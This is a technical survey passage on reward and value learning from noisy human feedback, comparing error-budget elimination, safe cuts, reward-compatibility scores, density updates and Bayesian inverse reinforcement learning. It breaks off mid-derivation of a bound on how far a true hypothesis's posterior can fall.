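After each batch, every candidate gets one vote for each answer it agrees with. Let $J_\theta(\xi)$ be the total reward that candidate $\theta$ gives to clip $\xi$, and let $y_j$ be 1 if the person prefers the second clip of pair $j$ and 0 if they prefer the first. The voting function for batch $i$ is

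$$V_i(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{H}\big((1-2y_j)(J_\theta(\xi_j^0) - J_\theta(\xi_j^1))\big)$$

where $\mathbf{H}$ is 1 if the number in the brackets is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. A strict learner keeps only candidates with all $N$ votes. Batch cutting keeps every candidate with

$$V_i(\theta) \ge \lfloor (1-\gamma)N \rfloor$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. The designer chooses $\gamma$, the conservativeness level, as an upper limit on the share of false answers in a batch. With $N = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, a candidate needs eight votes to stay.

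The whole procedure repeats four steps:

1. The learner draws 16 candidate networks from the surviving set.
2. It plans robot movements with the average of their rewards, cuts the recordings into clips, and picks pairs of clips on which the 16 disagree. In most of the experiments, at least five networks have to prefer each clip.
3. The person answers a batch of these questions.
4. The learner counts the votes and removes every candidate with too few.

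Lemma 5.2 guarantees that the true reward survives every batch if no batch contains more than $\lceil \gamma N \rceil$ false answers. The true reward gets a vote for each true answer, and each batch contains at least $N - \lceil \gamma N \rceil = \lfloor (1-\gamma)N \rfloor$ true answers, which is the number of votes required to survive.

In their conference slides, Xie and colleagues call the method "Error Agnostic". The name is accurate in that the learner never has to work out which answers are false. However, the learner still needs a reliable limit on how many are false, and the lemma does not cover a batch with more false answers than that limit.

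To see how the vote works, suppose the robot with two weights asks three questions as one batch. The first is the choice between A and B, which the person gets wrong. The second is the earlier choice between C and D, and the third compares plan E (0.9, 0.4) with plan F (0.1, 0.6). The person answers the last two truthfully, preferring C and E.

| Candidate (tidiness, quiet) | Agrees with "A" (false) | Agrees with "C" | Agrees with "E" | Votes |
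|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.8), the true weights | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| (−0.1, 0.9) | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| (−0.6, 0.7) | No | No | No | 0 |

A strict learner keeps only candidates with three votes, so it rules out the true objective. With $\gamma = 1/3$, the robot also keeps candidates with two votes, including the true objective. But a wrong candidate has the most votes, and the remaining candidates cover an area of 2 out of the original 4. If all three answers had been true, strict cuts would have left an area of 0.375, while the two-vote rule would still have left 2.

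Unlike Ulam's game, batch cutting resets the number of false answers allowed with every batch. A candidate can therefore contradict two answers out of ten each time and stay in the set forever. The true reward also has to pass every batch, so one batch with too many false answers removes it, however well it did in the others.

The learner also can't store the whole surviving set described in the lemma, because nobody can list all the surviving networks. Instead, it uses gradient-based optimization to find 16 networks that satisfy a smoothed version of the voting rule. It discards any that fail the exact rule and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the others. The lemma guarantees that the true reward is still in the full surviving set, but not that any of the 16 networks resembles it.

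### Tests with simulated people

Xie and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks. A cart had to swing up a pole and balance it, a two-legged walker had to walk, and a humanoid had to stand up from the floor. A robot hand had to turn a cube to a target position in one task and a model bunny in another. In the sixth task, a four-legged robot had to stand up on its back legs.

A computer program, rather than people, compared each pair of clips using the task's true reward, and the experimenters flipped a random selection of its answers in each batch. The baseline method was based on PEBBLE, an earlier system that fits reward networks to all the recorded preferences at once, without eliminating any candidates. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which PEBBLE's performance fell by 20% when a tenth of the answers were false.

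The scores below are averages over five runs, measured with the true reward. The second column gives the score when the planner uses the true reward.

| Task | True reward | PEBBLE-based, 0% false | Batch cutting, 0% false | PEBBLE-based, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Walker | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
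| Humanoid | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

With only true answers, the two methods did about equally well on the first two tasks. When 30% of the answers were false, the PEBBLE-based method lost 70% of its score on the cart and pole, while batch cutting lost 19%. On the walker, the losses were 38% and 9%. The humanoid results are harder to interpret because both methods fell well short of the true reward even without false answers, and the runs varied a lot. Batch cutting also did better on the other three tasks when the experimenters flipped some of the answers.

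The results support the idea that a learner should tolerate some contradictions. They are weaker evidence that a designer could get the same benefit with real people, because the main tests set $\gamma$ equal to the true share of false answers, which a designer wouldn't know.

Another experiment varied $\gamma$ while keeping the share of false answers at 20%. With $\gamma = 0$, performance dropped significantly. With $\gamma = 0.3$, it was about as good as with the correct value, which suggests that overestimating the error rate somewhat does little harm. But this test covered only the walker. Xie and colleagues expect a higher $\gamma$ to require more questions in general, since each batch then removes less. They allowed for this in their own experiments by giving the walker 80 batches (800 answers) when all the answers were true and 120 batches (1,200 answers) when 20% were false.

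The theory doesn't say how many more questions the cautious version needs. Xie and colleagues prove that, with no false answers, the learned reward will mispredict at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the person's choices, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after

$$O\!\left(\zeta\left(d\log\zeta + \log\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\delta}\right)\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

answers. Here $d$ measures how flexible the class of reward networks is, and $\zeta$ measures how often candidates close to the truth still disagree with one another. The proof relies on every survivor agreeing with every answer so far. Once $\gamma$ is above zero that is no longer true, so the bound doesn't apply to the version that tolerates errors.

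The caution also applies only to eliminating candidates, not to acting, since the robot maximizes the average reward of the 16 networks. Suppose 15 of them rate an action at 0.2 and one rates it at −1, the worst possible score. The average is 0.125, so the robot may well choose the action. Keeping a candidate that differs from the rest protects the person only if it can influence what the robot does.

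### How often a batch exceeds its budget

Lemma 5.2 requires every batch to stay within its budget. Xie and colleagues appear to have flipped the same number of answers in each batch. If so, a matching $\gamma$ guaranteed that the requirement was met. Real errors aren't spread so evenly. If a person answers each question wrongly with probability 0.2, independently of the others, some batches of ten will contain no errors and some four.

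Suppose $\gamma$ is set to the average error rate, with $N = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, so that a batch may contain up to two false answers. A binomial calculation, which is not from Xie and colleagues, gives a 0.32 probability of three or more. The true reward therefore passes one batch with probability 0.68 and all of 20 batches with probability $0.68^{20}$, or about 0.0004. The learner will almost certainly eliminate the true reward within 200 answers.

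A larger $\gamma$ helps, but it also makes it easier for wrong candidates to survive. The table compares the true reward with a candidate that has a 50% chance of agreeing with each answer. The last column gives the number of answers needed to reduce a million such candidates to fewer than one on average.

| $\gamma$ | Votes needed | Truth passes one batch | Truth passes 20 batches | Chance candidate passes one batch | Answers to remove a million chance candidates |
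|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.68 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 300 |

At $\gamma = 0.5$ the true objective survives 20 batches with probability 0.88, a large improvement, but removing the chance candidates takes six times as many answers. Stopping early at $\gamma = 0.2$ doesn't solve the problem, because by the time the chance candidates are gone, after five batches, the true objective has only a 14% chance of remaining.

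Much of the trouble comes from the small batches. If the learner instead keeps one running total over all 200 answers and eliminates a candidate at its 61st contradiction, the true reward is contradicted about 40 times on average and survives with probability above 0.999. A chance candidate is contradicted about 100 times on average, and fewer than one in 100 million survives. The running total is therefore less likely to eliminate the true reward than any setting in the table, and over 200 answers it removes far more chance candidates than $\gamma = 0.5$, the safest of those settings. However, the learner can't eliminate anything during the first 60 answers, so it can't focus its early questions on the candidates that will eventually survive.

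Ruling out the true reward doesn't always ruin the result, because a similar reward that remains may rank nearly all behaviours the same way. This is most likely when the false answers concern pairs that the person finds almost equally good. A false answer to an obvious question is more damaging, since it counts against the true reward and all those similar to it. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a person who repeats the same misunderstanding across questions will give more false answers than any of these budgets allow.

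### When no single answer gives a safe cut

Batch cutting tests candidates one at a time, which works for a sample of 16 networks but doesn't produce a region with a simple shape. The methods that cut near the centre need a convex region, and allowing an error budget usually makes the region non-convex. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a way to avoid this problem for rewards that are weighted sums.

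The paper's main example is a website that sets prices for holiday apartments. Each apartment has a list of features $x$, and a guest's true valuation is $\theta^\star \cdot x$, where the weights $\theta^\star$ are hidden. The site proposes a price and sees only whether the guest books. A booking implies that $\theta^\star \cdot x$ is at least the price, which restricts $\theta^\star$ to a half-space, just as a comparison between two plans does. Some guests, whom the paper calls irrational, give false answers that contradict $\theta^\star$. The site can't repeat a question and take the majority answer, because it doesn't choose which apartment comes next.

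Suppose first that the learner knows at most $c$ answers will be false. Before cutting its region of candidate weights, it collects a group of answers whose boundaries all pass through roughly the same central point. The candidates that contradict at most $c$ of these answers form the protected region. This region must contain the true weights, so a cut is safe if every candidate it removes contradicts at least $c+1$ of the answers.

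Waiting until one of the answers itself provides a safe cut works with two weights, where $3c+1$ answers are always enough. With three weights, it can fail no matter how many answers the learner collects, even if all of them are true. For example, the boundaries from the answers can form the sides of a many-sided pyramid balanced on its tip, with the true weights inside it and the central point at the tip. Just outside each side, a thin region contradicts only the answer that produced that side. A learner with $c = 1$ has to keep all these thin regions, so it can't cut along any side.

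However, it can cut horizontally through the tip. If the pyramid has enough sides, every point below the tip contradicts several answers, so the cut is safe even though it matches none of the questions.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that such a cut always exists after

$$2dc(d+1) + 1$$

answers, where $d$ is the number of weights. This count includes only questions on which the candidates still disagree substantially. The argument has three steps.

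The convex hull of the protected region is the smallest convex region that contains it. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the hull is a weighted average of at most $d+1$ protected points. The points that agree with a given answer form a half-space, which is convex, so any answer that contradicts the average must contradict at least one of those protected points. At most $c$ answers contradict each protected point, so at most $c(d+1)$ contradict each point in the hull.

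The next step is to place $2d$ test points around the centre, one a small step forward and one a small step back along each of $d$ perpendicular directions. Every answer contradicts at least one of them. After $2dc(d+1)+1$ answers, some test point must have at least $c(d+1)+1$ contradictions, because if each had at most $c(d+1)$, the total would be at most $2dc(d+1)$, which is less than the number of answers. A point in the hull can't have that many contradictions, so this test point lies outside it.

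Finally, because the protected region is convex and the test point lies outside it, a flat boundary can always separate the two. Cutting along this boundary can't remove the truth, because the whole protected region is kept. The boundary also passes close to the centre, as the test point does, so the cut is proven to remove at least about 7% of the volume, compared with at least 37% for a cut exactly through the centre of gravity.

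The learner needs many answers to make a cut safely. With ten weights, the theorem requires 221 answers before a cut if one answer may be false, and 1,101 if five may be. Finding the cut also takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to consider every way of discarding $c$ answers as false. For 1,101 answers and $c = 5$, there are about 13 trillion ways. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suspect that some of the dependence on $d$ comes from their choice of test points and could be avoided, but they regard the factor from Carathéodory's theorem as inherent to the approach.

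The learner needs $O(d\log(d/\varepsilon))$ safe cuts before it can price every apartment to within $\varepsilon$ of the guest's true valuation. Multiplying by the number of answers per cut gives a bound on how often it prices an apartment less accurately than that:

$$O\big((d^2c+1)\,d\log(d/\varepsilon)\big)$$

With $c = 0$ this matches the best possible result for a learner that gets only true answers, up to a constant factor.

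### An unknown number of false answers

A designer rarely knows $c$, and the learner can't measure it because it never finds out which answers were false. Krishnamurthy and colleagues handle this by running several copies of the method, which they call layers, side by side. For $T$ rounds there are about $\log_2 T$ layers, and each has an error budget that grows only with $\log T$. In every round, the learner picks layer $j$ with probability $2^{-j}$, and that layer sets the price and learns from the answer.

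Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are false. Layer 1 handles about half the rounds, so it receives about 50 false answers, which may be more than it can tolerate and make it rule out the true objective. Layer 7 handles one round in 128, so it receives less than one false answer on average and almost certainly keeps the true objective. Even an adversary who plans the false answers can't aim them at layer 7, because the learner picks the layer for each round at random.

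The cautious layers learn slowly because they receive so few answers, but they can correct the others. Whenever a layer makes a cut, every less cautious layer makes the same cut. If a less cautious layer has lost the true weights, these cuts remove the wrong weights on which it had settled, so it can't mislead the learner indefinitely, although they never restore the true ones. The protection comes from keeping a second set that fewer false answers can affect, which could be useful well beyond pricing.

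Let $C$ be the actual number of false answers, which the learner doesn't know. The regret is the learner's total loss, which here counts the rounds in which its price is off by more than $\varepsilon$. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that, except with a small probability $\beta$, the regret is at most

$$O\!\left((C + \log T)\,d^3\,\log\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{T}{\beta}\,\log\frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

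When $C$ is small, this grows only with powers of $\log T$, so the learner is almost always accurate over a long run. Each additional false answer adds a roughly fixed amount, though $d^3$ is already 1,000 with ten weights.

The bound is useful only if false answers are rare. If a person errs in 20% of rounds, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound grows faster than the number of rounds. It then guarantees nothing, since the learner can't be wrong more than $T$ times. Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave this case open. This gap is important for value learning because someone who answers questions for months will probably keep making mistakes at some steady rate.

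Their paper also includes a much simpler method that doesn't eliminate any candidates. It keeps one estimate of the weights and moves it slightly after each answer, in steps that shrink over time. If the loss in each round is the distance between the price and the guest's true valuation, the total loss is $O(\sqrt{T} + C)$. A false answer adds only a limited amount to this learner's loss because, as they put it, "there is no notion of a shrinking knowledge set" from which the truth could disappear. When nearly all answers are true, the cutting method has the better guarantee, since $\sqrt{T}$ eventually grows much faster than any power of $\log T$. Later methods try to combine both advantages by keeping a density over all the candidates, so that a false answer makes the true weights seem less likely without ruling them out.

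## Grading hypotheses instead of deleting them

An error budget still either keeps a candidate or deletes it. A candidate that has used up its budget counts as much as one that fits every answer, and one more contradiction removes it. The alternative is to give each candidate a grade that falls as evidence goes against it. A grade keeps more information, but a designer still has to decide how fast it should fall, and a grade that falls very fast works much like deletion.

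### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

For a learner that watches demonstrations, the counterpart of the version space is the feasible reward set. It contains every reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. Let $J^{\pi}(r)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under reward function $r$, let $J^*(r)$ be the most that any policy can earn, and let $\pi_E$ be the policy of the person giving the demonstration. The feasible set is then

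$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r : J^{\pi_E}(r) = J^*(r) \,\}$$

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, show what this all-or-nothing test misses. A person can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and picks the muffin. Here are three reward functions that might explain the choice:

| Reward function | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Shortfall of the muffin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
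| $r_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $r_3$ | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

All three rank something above the muffin, so none of them is in the feasible set. But under $r_1$ the person made a nearly perfect choice, and under $r_2$ they made a terrible one. Lazzati and colleagues therefore score each reward function by how far the demonstrated behaviour falls short of the best available:

$$\overline{C}(r) = J^*(r) - J^{\pi_E}(r)$$

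They call this score (non)compatibility, because a higher number means a worse fit. The feasible set consists of the rewards that score exactly zero.

The score depends only on what the person did. $r_3$ fits the choice of the muffin as well as $r_1$ does, although a system that maximized $r_3$ would serve soup. If the person likes cake almost as much as muffins and can't stand soup, acting on $r_1$ does little harm, while acting on $r_3$ gives them a lunch they can't stand. A low score is therefore a reason to keep considering a candidate, but a poor reason to act on it.

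The score also depends on scale. Dividing every entry of $r_2$ by 100 reduces its shortfall to 0.01, the same as $r_1$'s, though the muffin is still worthless under it. A reward function that gives zero to everything scores perfectly. Scores are comparable only after the designer has put all the candidates on a common scale.

### One exception among a million choices

Grading also avoids a problem that makes the feasible set unusable in large environments. Suppose a person faces $S$ different situations and chooses between the same two actions in each. The first action's reward is a single weight $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and the second action's reward is zero.

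If the person takes the first action in every situation, any $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If they take the second action in one situation, only $\theta = 0$ is feasible, because a positive weight makes that choice a mistake and a negative weight makes all the others mistakes. A learner that hasn't observed the person's choice in every situation can't determine which of these two sets is right, so with a million situations it needs at least a million observations. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, even if a few known features determine both the rewards and how the environment responds to actions.

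The difficulty comes from requiring exact optimality. If the million situations are equally common, a single exception raises the shortfall of $\theta = 1$ from zero to one millionth, and a learner can safely overlook a difference that small. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores the environment to estimate the most that a policy could earn under a given reward function, then subtracts the average that the demonstrations earned under the same function. When the environment has the simple structure just described, the amount of exploration needed depends on the number of features, the length of the task and the accuracy wanted, but not on the number of situations.

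The algorithm's last step is still a yes-or-no decision, though. It accepts a reward function if the shortfall is at most a threshold $\Delta$ and rejects it otherwise. Setting $\Delta = 0$ recovers the feasible set, and a larger $\Delta$ admits more candidates.

The algorithm only estimates the shortfall, so the designer also has to choose which mistake to risk. Suppose every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. A cutoff at $\Delta + \varepsilon$ keeps every reward function whose true shortfall is at most $\Delta$, but it may also keep some whose true shortfall is as high as $\Delta + 2\varepsilon$. A cutoff at $\Delta - \varepsilon$ keeps none whose true shortfall exceeds $\Delta$, but it may reject some that should stay. The first cutoff is clearly safer for a learner that can't restore what it has deleted. But $\Delta$ itself, an error budget measured in lost reward instead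 of contradictions, is still a guess about how imperfect the person is.

### When nobody demonstrates the best behaviour

Such budgets become more useful when several people give demonstrations. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each demonstrator $k$ comes with a declared bound $\epsilon_k$ on how far their behaviour falls short of the best. The learner keeps a reward function only if

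$$J^*(r) - J^{\pi_k}(r) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set of reward functions, and the true reward stays in it as long as no declared bound is too low. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. The set still contains a reward function that values everything equally, so the learner picks the one that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline policy.

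None of the demonstrators has to be good overall. In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, each demonstrator knew only one of the 20 shortcuts in a 20-by-20 grid. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal behaviour fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all twenty. With a standard method that fits a model of noisy choices to the pooled demonstrations, the shortfall only dropped from 0.564 to 0.550. Nineteen of the twenty demonstrators walk past any given shortcut, so a method that gives more reward to frequent behaviour will learn to reward walking past it.

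They found the same pattern with a small language model that had to solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. Kim and colleagues' method preferred the correct answer to a near miss 70% of the time on average, and the noisy-choice method did so 32% of the time, worse than chance.

These results for sets are impressive, but the grid test isn't quite a fair comparison, because the noisy-choice method used one fixed noise level for everyone and might have done better with a better-fitted one. The set method also relies on bounds that a designer usually won't know. If a bound is too low, the intersection can exclude the true reward, just as a strict cut does. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous bounds and tightening them gradually while watching how well the learned reward performs on validation data. They leave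 a more principled way to choose the bounds to future work.

### Reweighting every candidate

A learner can also do without a boundary. Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates*, return to the website that prices holiday apartments and learns only whether each guest books. (Podimata also co-wrote the paper by Krishnamurthy and colleagues that introduced safe cuts for this problem.) Their learner spreads a density over all the candidate weights, evenly at first, and then repeats three steps:

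1. It sets a price such that the candidates predicting a clearly higher valuation have the same total density as those predicting a clearly lower one. "Clearly" means by at least $\varepsilon/2$.
2. It sees whether the guest books.
3. It multiplies the density of candidates that clearly agree with the guest by 3/2, and of those that clearly disagree by 1/2. Candidates within $\varepsilon/2$ of the price keep the density they had.

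The total density stays at 1, because the gain on one side equals the loss on the other. No candidate ever reaches zero.

The proof follows the density inside a small ball of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around the true weights. A false answer can at worst halve it. A truthful answer to a price that was off by $\varepsilon$ or more multiplies it by 3/2, because the whole ball then lies clearly on the correct side. A truthful answer to a better price never reduces it. (This is the reason for the neutral zone in step 3. Without it, a price close to the true valuation could raise the density of half the ball and lower the rest.) If $C$ answers are false and the learner sets $L$ bad prices that get truthful answers, then

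$$\Phi_1 \left(\tfrac12\right)^{C} \left(\tfrac32\right)^{L} \le 1$$

where $\Phi_1$ is the density in the ball at the start. Solving for $L$ and adding the rounds with false answers gives a total of $O(C + d\log(1/\varepsilon))$ bad prices for $d$ weights.

For ten weights and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about 74 bad prices plus 2.7 for each false answer, provided the true weights aren't at the very edge of the range. By contrast, the rule with protected candidates needs 221 answers before its first cut if one of them may be false. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' bound for an unknown $C$ also increases more with each false answer, because it multiplies $C$ by factors that grow with the number of rounds. The density method doesn't require $C$ as an input either, and its bound is the best possible up to a constant factor.

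The difference is largest when people err at a steady rate, because the layered cutting method then gives no guarantee. The density bound still gives a weak one. If 20% of answers are false, it comes to 74 plus about 54% of the rounds.

This method can take too much computation, because each answer divides the candidates along new boundaries and the learner has to track the density of every piece. The number of pieces can grow like $T^d$ after $T$ answers, which is too many to track with ten weights and a thousand answers. Paes Leme and colleagues give a second version that runs in polynomial time. It sets the price using the average of all the candidates, weighted by density, and changes each candidate's density in proportion to how far its prediction lies from the price. If the loss in each round is the distance between the price and the guest's valuation, the total loss is $O(C_1 + d\log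 T)$. Here $C_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the guests' errors rather than their number, so a guest who misjudges an apartment by 0.01 adds only 0.01. For long runs with few errors, this loss is much smaller than the $\sqrt{T}$ of the simple method that moves a single estimate.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayes' rule gives the factors 3/2 and 1/2 for a learner that assumes a quarter of all answers are false. If half the weight is on candidates that agree with an answer and half on those that disagree, the rule multiplies the weight of each candidate that agrees by 0.75/0.5 and of each that disagrees by 0.25/0.5. Apart from the neutral zone, the density method is therefore a Bayesian learner with a fixed and rather pessimistic assumption about how often people answer falsely. Its guarantee holds even if that assumption is wrong, and even if an adversary picks which answers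 are false.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning applies the same rule to demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for cases where many reward functions explain the same behaviour and the expert may make mistakes. The prior $P(r)$ can include general knowledge about the task, for example that most states carry almost no reward. The likelihood is a model of noisy choice, in which the person usually picks good actions and picks bad ones more rarely the worse they are:

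$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*_r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*_r(s,a')}}$$

$Q^*_r(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. $\alpha$, often called the rationality coefficient, sets how much the learner trusts the person's choices. At $\alpha = 0$ the learner treats the choices as random, and as $\alpha$ grows it treats them as closer to perfect. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the likelihoods of all the observed choices, which gives the posterior.

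At $\alpha = 1$, the choice to eat the muffin is about twice as likely under $r_1$ as under $r_2$, and at $\alpha = 10$ it is about 10,000 times as likely. The noisy-choice model can therefore separate these two candidates, which an error budget can't do because each of them contradicts the choice once. The model takes into account the size of the apparent mistake, and a person may easily pass up 0.01 of reward but seldom passes up 1.

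Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on simulated experts that were good but not optimal. Some had stopped learning early, and others planned for slightly less than the full length of the task. In random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the method's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier inverse reinforcement learning algorithm.

Learners usually can't compute the posterior exactly, so they approximate it, and a bad approximation can effectively eliminate a hypothesis. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out that an earlier fast method produced a far narrower spread of rewards than the true posterior. A learner using it would treat plausible objectives as nearly impossible without any evidence against them. Their method approximates the distribution of the $Q^*$ values and calculates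 the rewards from those, which takes much less computation than solving a planning problem for each candidate reward. It is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels, in two Atari games.

### Ten answers under three rules

To compare the rules, suppose a person has answered ten questions. Hypothesis A contradicts one answer, and hypothesis B contradicts that answer and one other. A and B are the only candidates and have equal priors.

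| Rule | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict elimination | Deleted | Deleted |
| Error budget of two | Kept | Kept |
| Bayes, assuming 1% of answers are false | 99% | 1% |
| Bayes, assuming 20% of answers are false | 80% | 20% |

If the learner assumes that each answer is false with probability $e$, independently of the others, then A gives the ten answers a probability of $e(1-e)^9$ and B gives them $e^2(1-e)^8$. Dividing one by the other leaves

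$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{1-e}{e}$$

This is 99 to 1 when $e$ is 1% and 4 to 1 when it is 20%. (The density method's 25% would make it 3 to 1.) The person gave the same ten answers in both cases, and only the designer's assumption changed.

Each further contradiction multiplies the odds by the same factor. At an assumed error rate of 1%, three extra contradictions put a hypothesis behind by nearly a million to one. At 20%, it takes ten. Neither learner has deleted the hypothesis, but the one that assumes 1% has all but abandoned it after three answers that might have been slips. The assumed error rate therefore determines how many contradictions it takes to effectively rule out a hypothesis in a posterior, much as the size of the budget does for a set.

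Recovery takes equally long whether the learner assumes a 1% or a 20% error rate, because in both cases one more answer that fits B and contradicts A makes the two hypotheses equally likely. The assumed rate does affect how confident the learner is in the meantime, which matters if it stops asking or starts acting once it is confident enough. Suppose a learner starts over with equal priors, asks only questions on which A and B disagree, and stops when either hypothesis reaches 99%. If it assumes a 1% error rate, it stops after the first answer, so if people actually err 20% of the time, it settles on the wrong hypothesis one time in five. If it correctly assumes 20%, it waits until one hypothesis is four answers ahead, which takes about seven questions on average, and it is wrong about one time in 257.

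### Choosing the error rate

Designers often pick this number by hand. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) sets the noise to assume about a 7% chance that someone marked the wrong option. If the assumed noise is too low relative to the learner's initial uncertainty, predictions on new comparisons improve for a few questions and then steadily get worse. If it is too high, they barely improve.

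Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people with different levels of rationality and found that overestimating the level did much more damage than underestimating it. Their proofs suggest why. If the person never errs, the true reward is among those that best fit the choices at any value of $\alpha$, so a low value only makes the learner less confident than it could be. If the person does err, the likelihood of the true reward after a mistaken choice falls exponentially as $\alpha$ rises. They advise designers who can't estimate $\alpha$ well to prefer an underestimate.

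Work on searching with yes-or-no questions supports the same advice. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses a learner that reweights hypotheses by Bayes' rule, and its guarantees hold only if the assumed error rate is at least as high as the true one. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) describes an older, more cautious method that changed its weights less than a third as much as Bayes' rule would. This caution increased the number of questions only by a constant factor.

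Measuring the error rate is better still. Ghosal and colleagues did this by giving people a known reward to pursue and seeing how well they pursued it. In a study with seven users, the measured value gave better results than a default of 1 when people had to steer through a grid with slippery controls. It made little difference for simple comparisons, where people were already close to optimal. But a designer can't always give someone an artificial goal and expect them to behave as they would with their own.

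*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) instead uses the comparisons themselves to estimate the share of reversed answers. It fits the reward on some comparisons and estimates the error rate on others, because using the same comparisons for both makes people look more reliable than they are. The method works only if fewer than half the answers are reversed. If more than half are, a person with the opposite preferences who rarely errs would produce the same data.

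A single rate also treats all questions alike. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 treats the answer as correct, 1/2 makes it uninformative, and anything lower treats it as more likely reversed than not. This is more realistic, since people misjudge some questions far more often than others. The weights need firm limits, though, because a learner free to choose any weights could retain a hypothesis by discounting every answer that contradicts it.

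### What each approach does better

The strongest argument for posteriors is that they use all the evidence. The error budget of two did not take into account that A fits the answers better than B. A learner with a posterior can use such differences from the first answer onwards to choose its next questions, whereas a learner with a large error budget has to wait until some candidate exceeds it. The learner with a posterior can also recover from a run of false answers.

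Using sets, however, requires much less knowledge about how people go wrong. A budget of two errors works whichever two answers are false, even if both come from the same misunderstanding. The posterior in the example assumes that every error is independent and equally likely, and it can put high probability on the wrong objective if that is false. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that applying the usual noisy-choice model to people who are irrational in other ways can work so badly that the learner would do better to keep its prior and ignore the behaviour. Kim and colleagues prove something similar for imperfect demonstrators by constructing cases where the feasible set comes arbitrarily close to the right answer, while two standard likelihood-based methods remain wrong by a fixed amount.

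The guarantee of a set is also easier to check. A designer can re-ask some questions to test the claim that the set still contains the true objective unless the person made more than two mistakes. An empty set shows that something is wrong, but a posterior over a fixed list of hypotheses always adds up to 100%, so it doesn't reveal such a problem by itself. If A had contradicted eight of the ten answers and B nine, a learner assuming a 1% error rate would still favour A by 99 to 1.

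A designer can use the same record of answers to compute a posterior over the hypotheses and to count how many answers each one contradicts. The designer can then use the posterior to choose questions, and the counts to check whether even the leading hypothesis contradicts more answers than the assumed error rate makes plausible.

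## How much evidence an elimination should need

A learner that grades its hypotheses could keep them all forever, but the extra computation and questions add up, so most designers will want to drop the least likely at some point. They can choose that point by deciding how much risk of ever losing the true hypothesis is acceptable, or by comparing the harm from a wrong elimination with the computation and questions saved by dropping the hypothesis.

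### How far the true hypothesis can fall

A run of false answers makes the true hypothesis look unlikely, but seldom extremely unlikely. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how far the true hypothesis's posterior falls. The paper's hypotheses are theories about the world that a safety check uses to predict harm, but the proof applies equally to value hypotheses that predict a person's answers.

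The proof tracks $W_t = 1/P(h^* \mid D_t)$, the inverse of the posterior probability of the true hypothesis $h^*$ given the first $t$ answers, $D_t$. $W_t$ rises when the true hypothesis becomes less probable. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, so $W_0$ is 1,000. The person answers falsely 20% of the time, and half the hypotheses predict one answer to the first question and half predict the other.

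- With probability 0.8 the answer is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of the true hypothesis by 0.8/0.5, and $W$ falls to 625.
- With probability 0.2 the answer is false. The rule multiplies the posterior by 0.2/0.5, and $W$ rises to 2,500.

The average of the two is $0.8 \times 625 + 0.2 \times 2{,}500 = 1{,}000$, which is where $W$ started.

The same thing happens with any question. Let $m(z)$ be the probability that the learner gives to answer $z$, averaged over all its hypotheses by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies $W$ by $m(z)/P(z \mid h^*)$, and answer $z$ actually occurs with probability $P(z \mid h^*)$. The two copies of $P(z \mid h^*)$ cancel:

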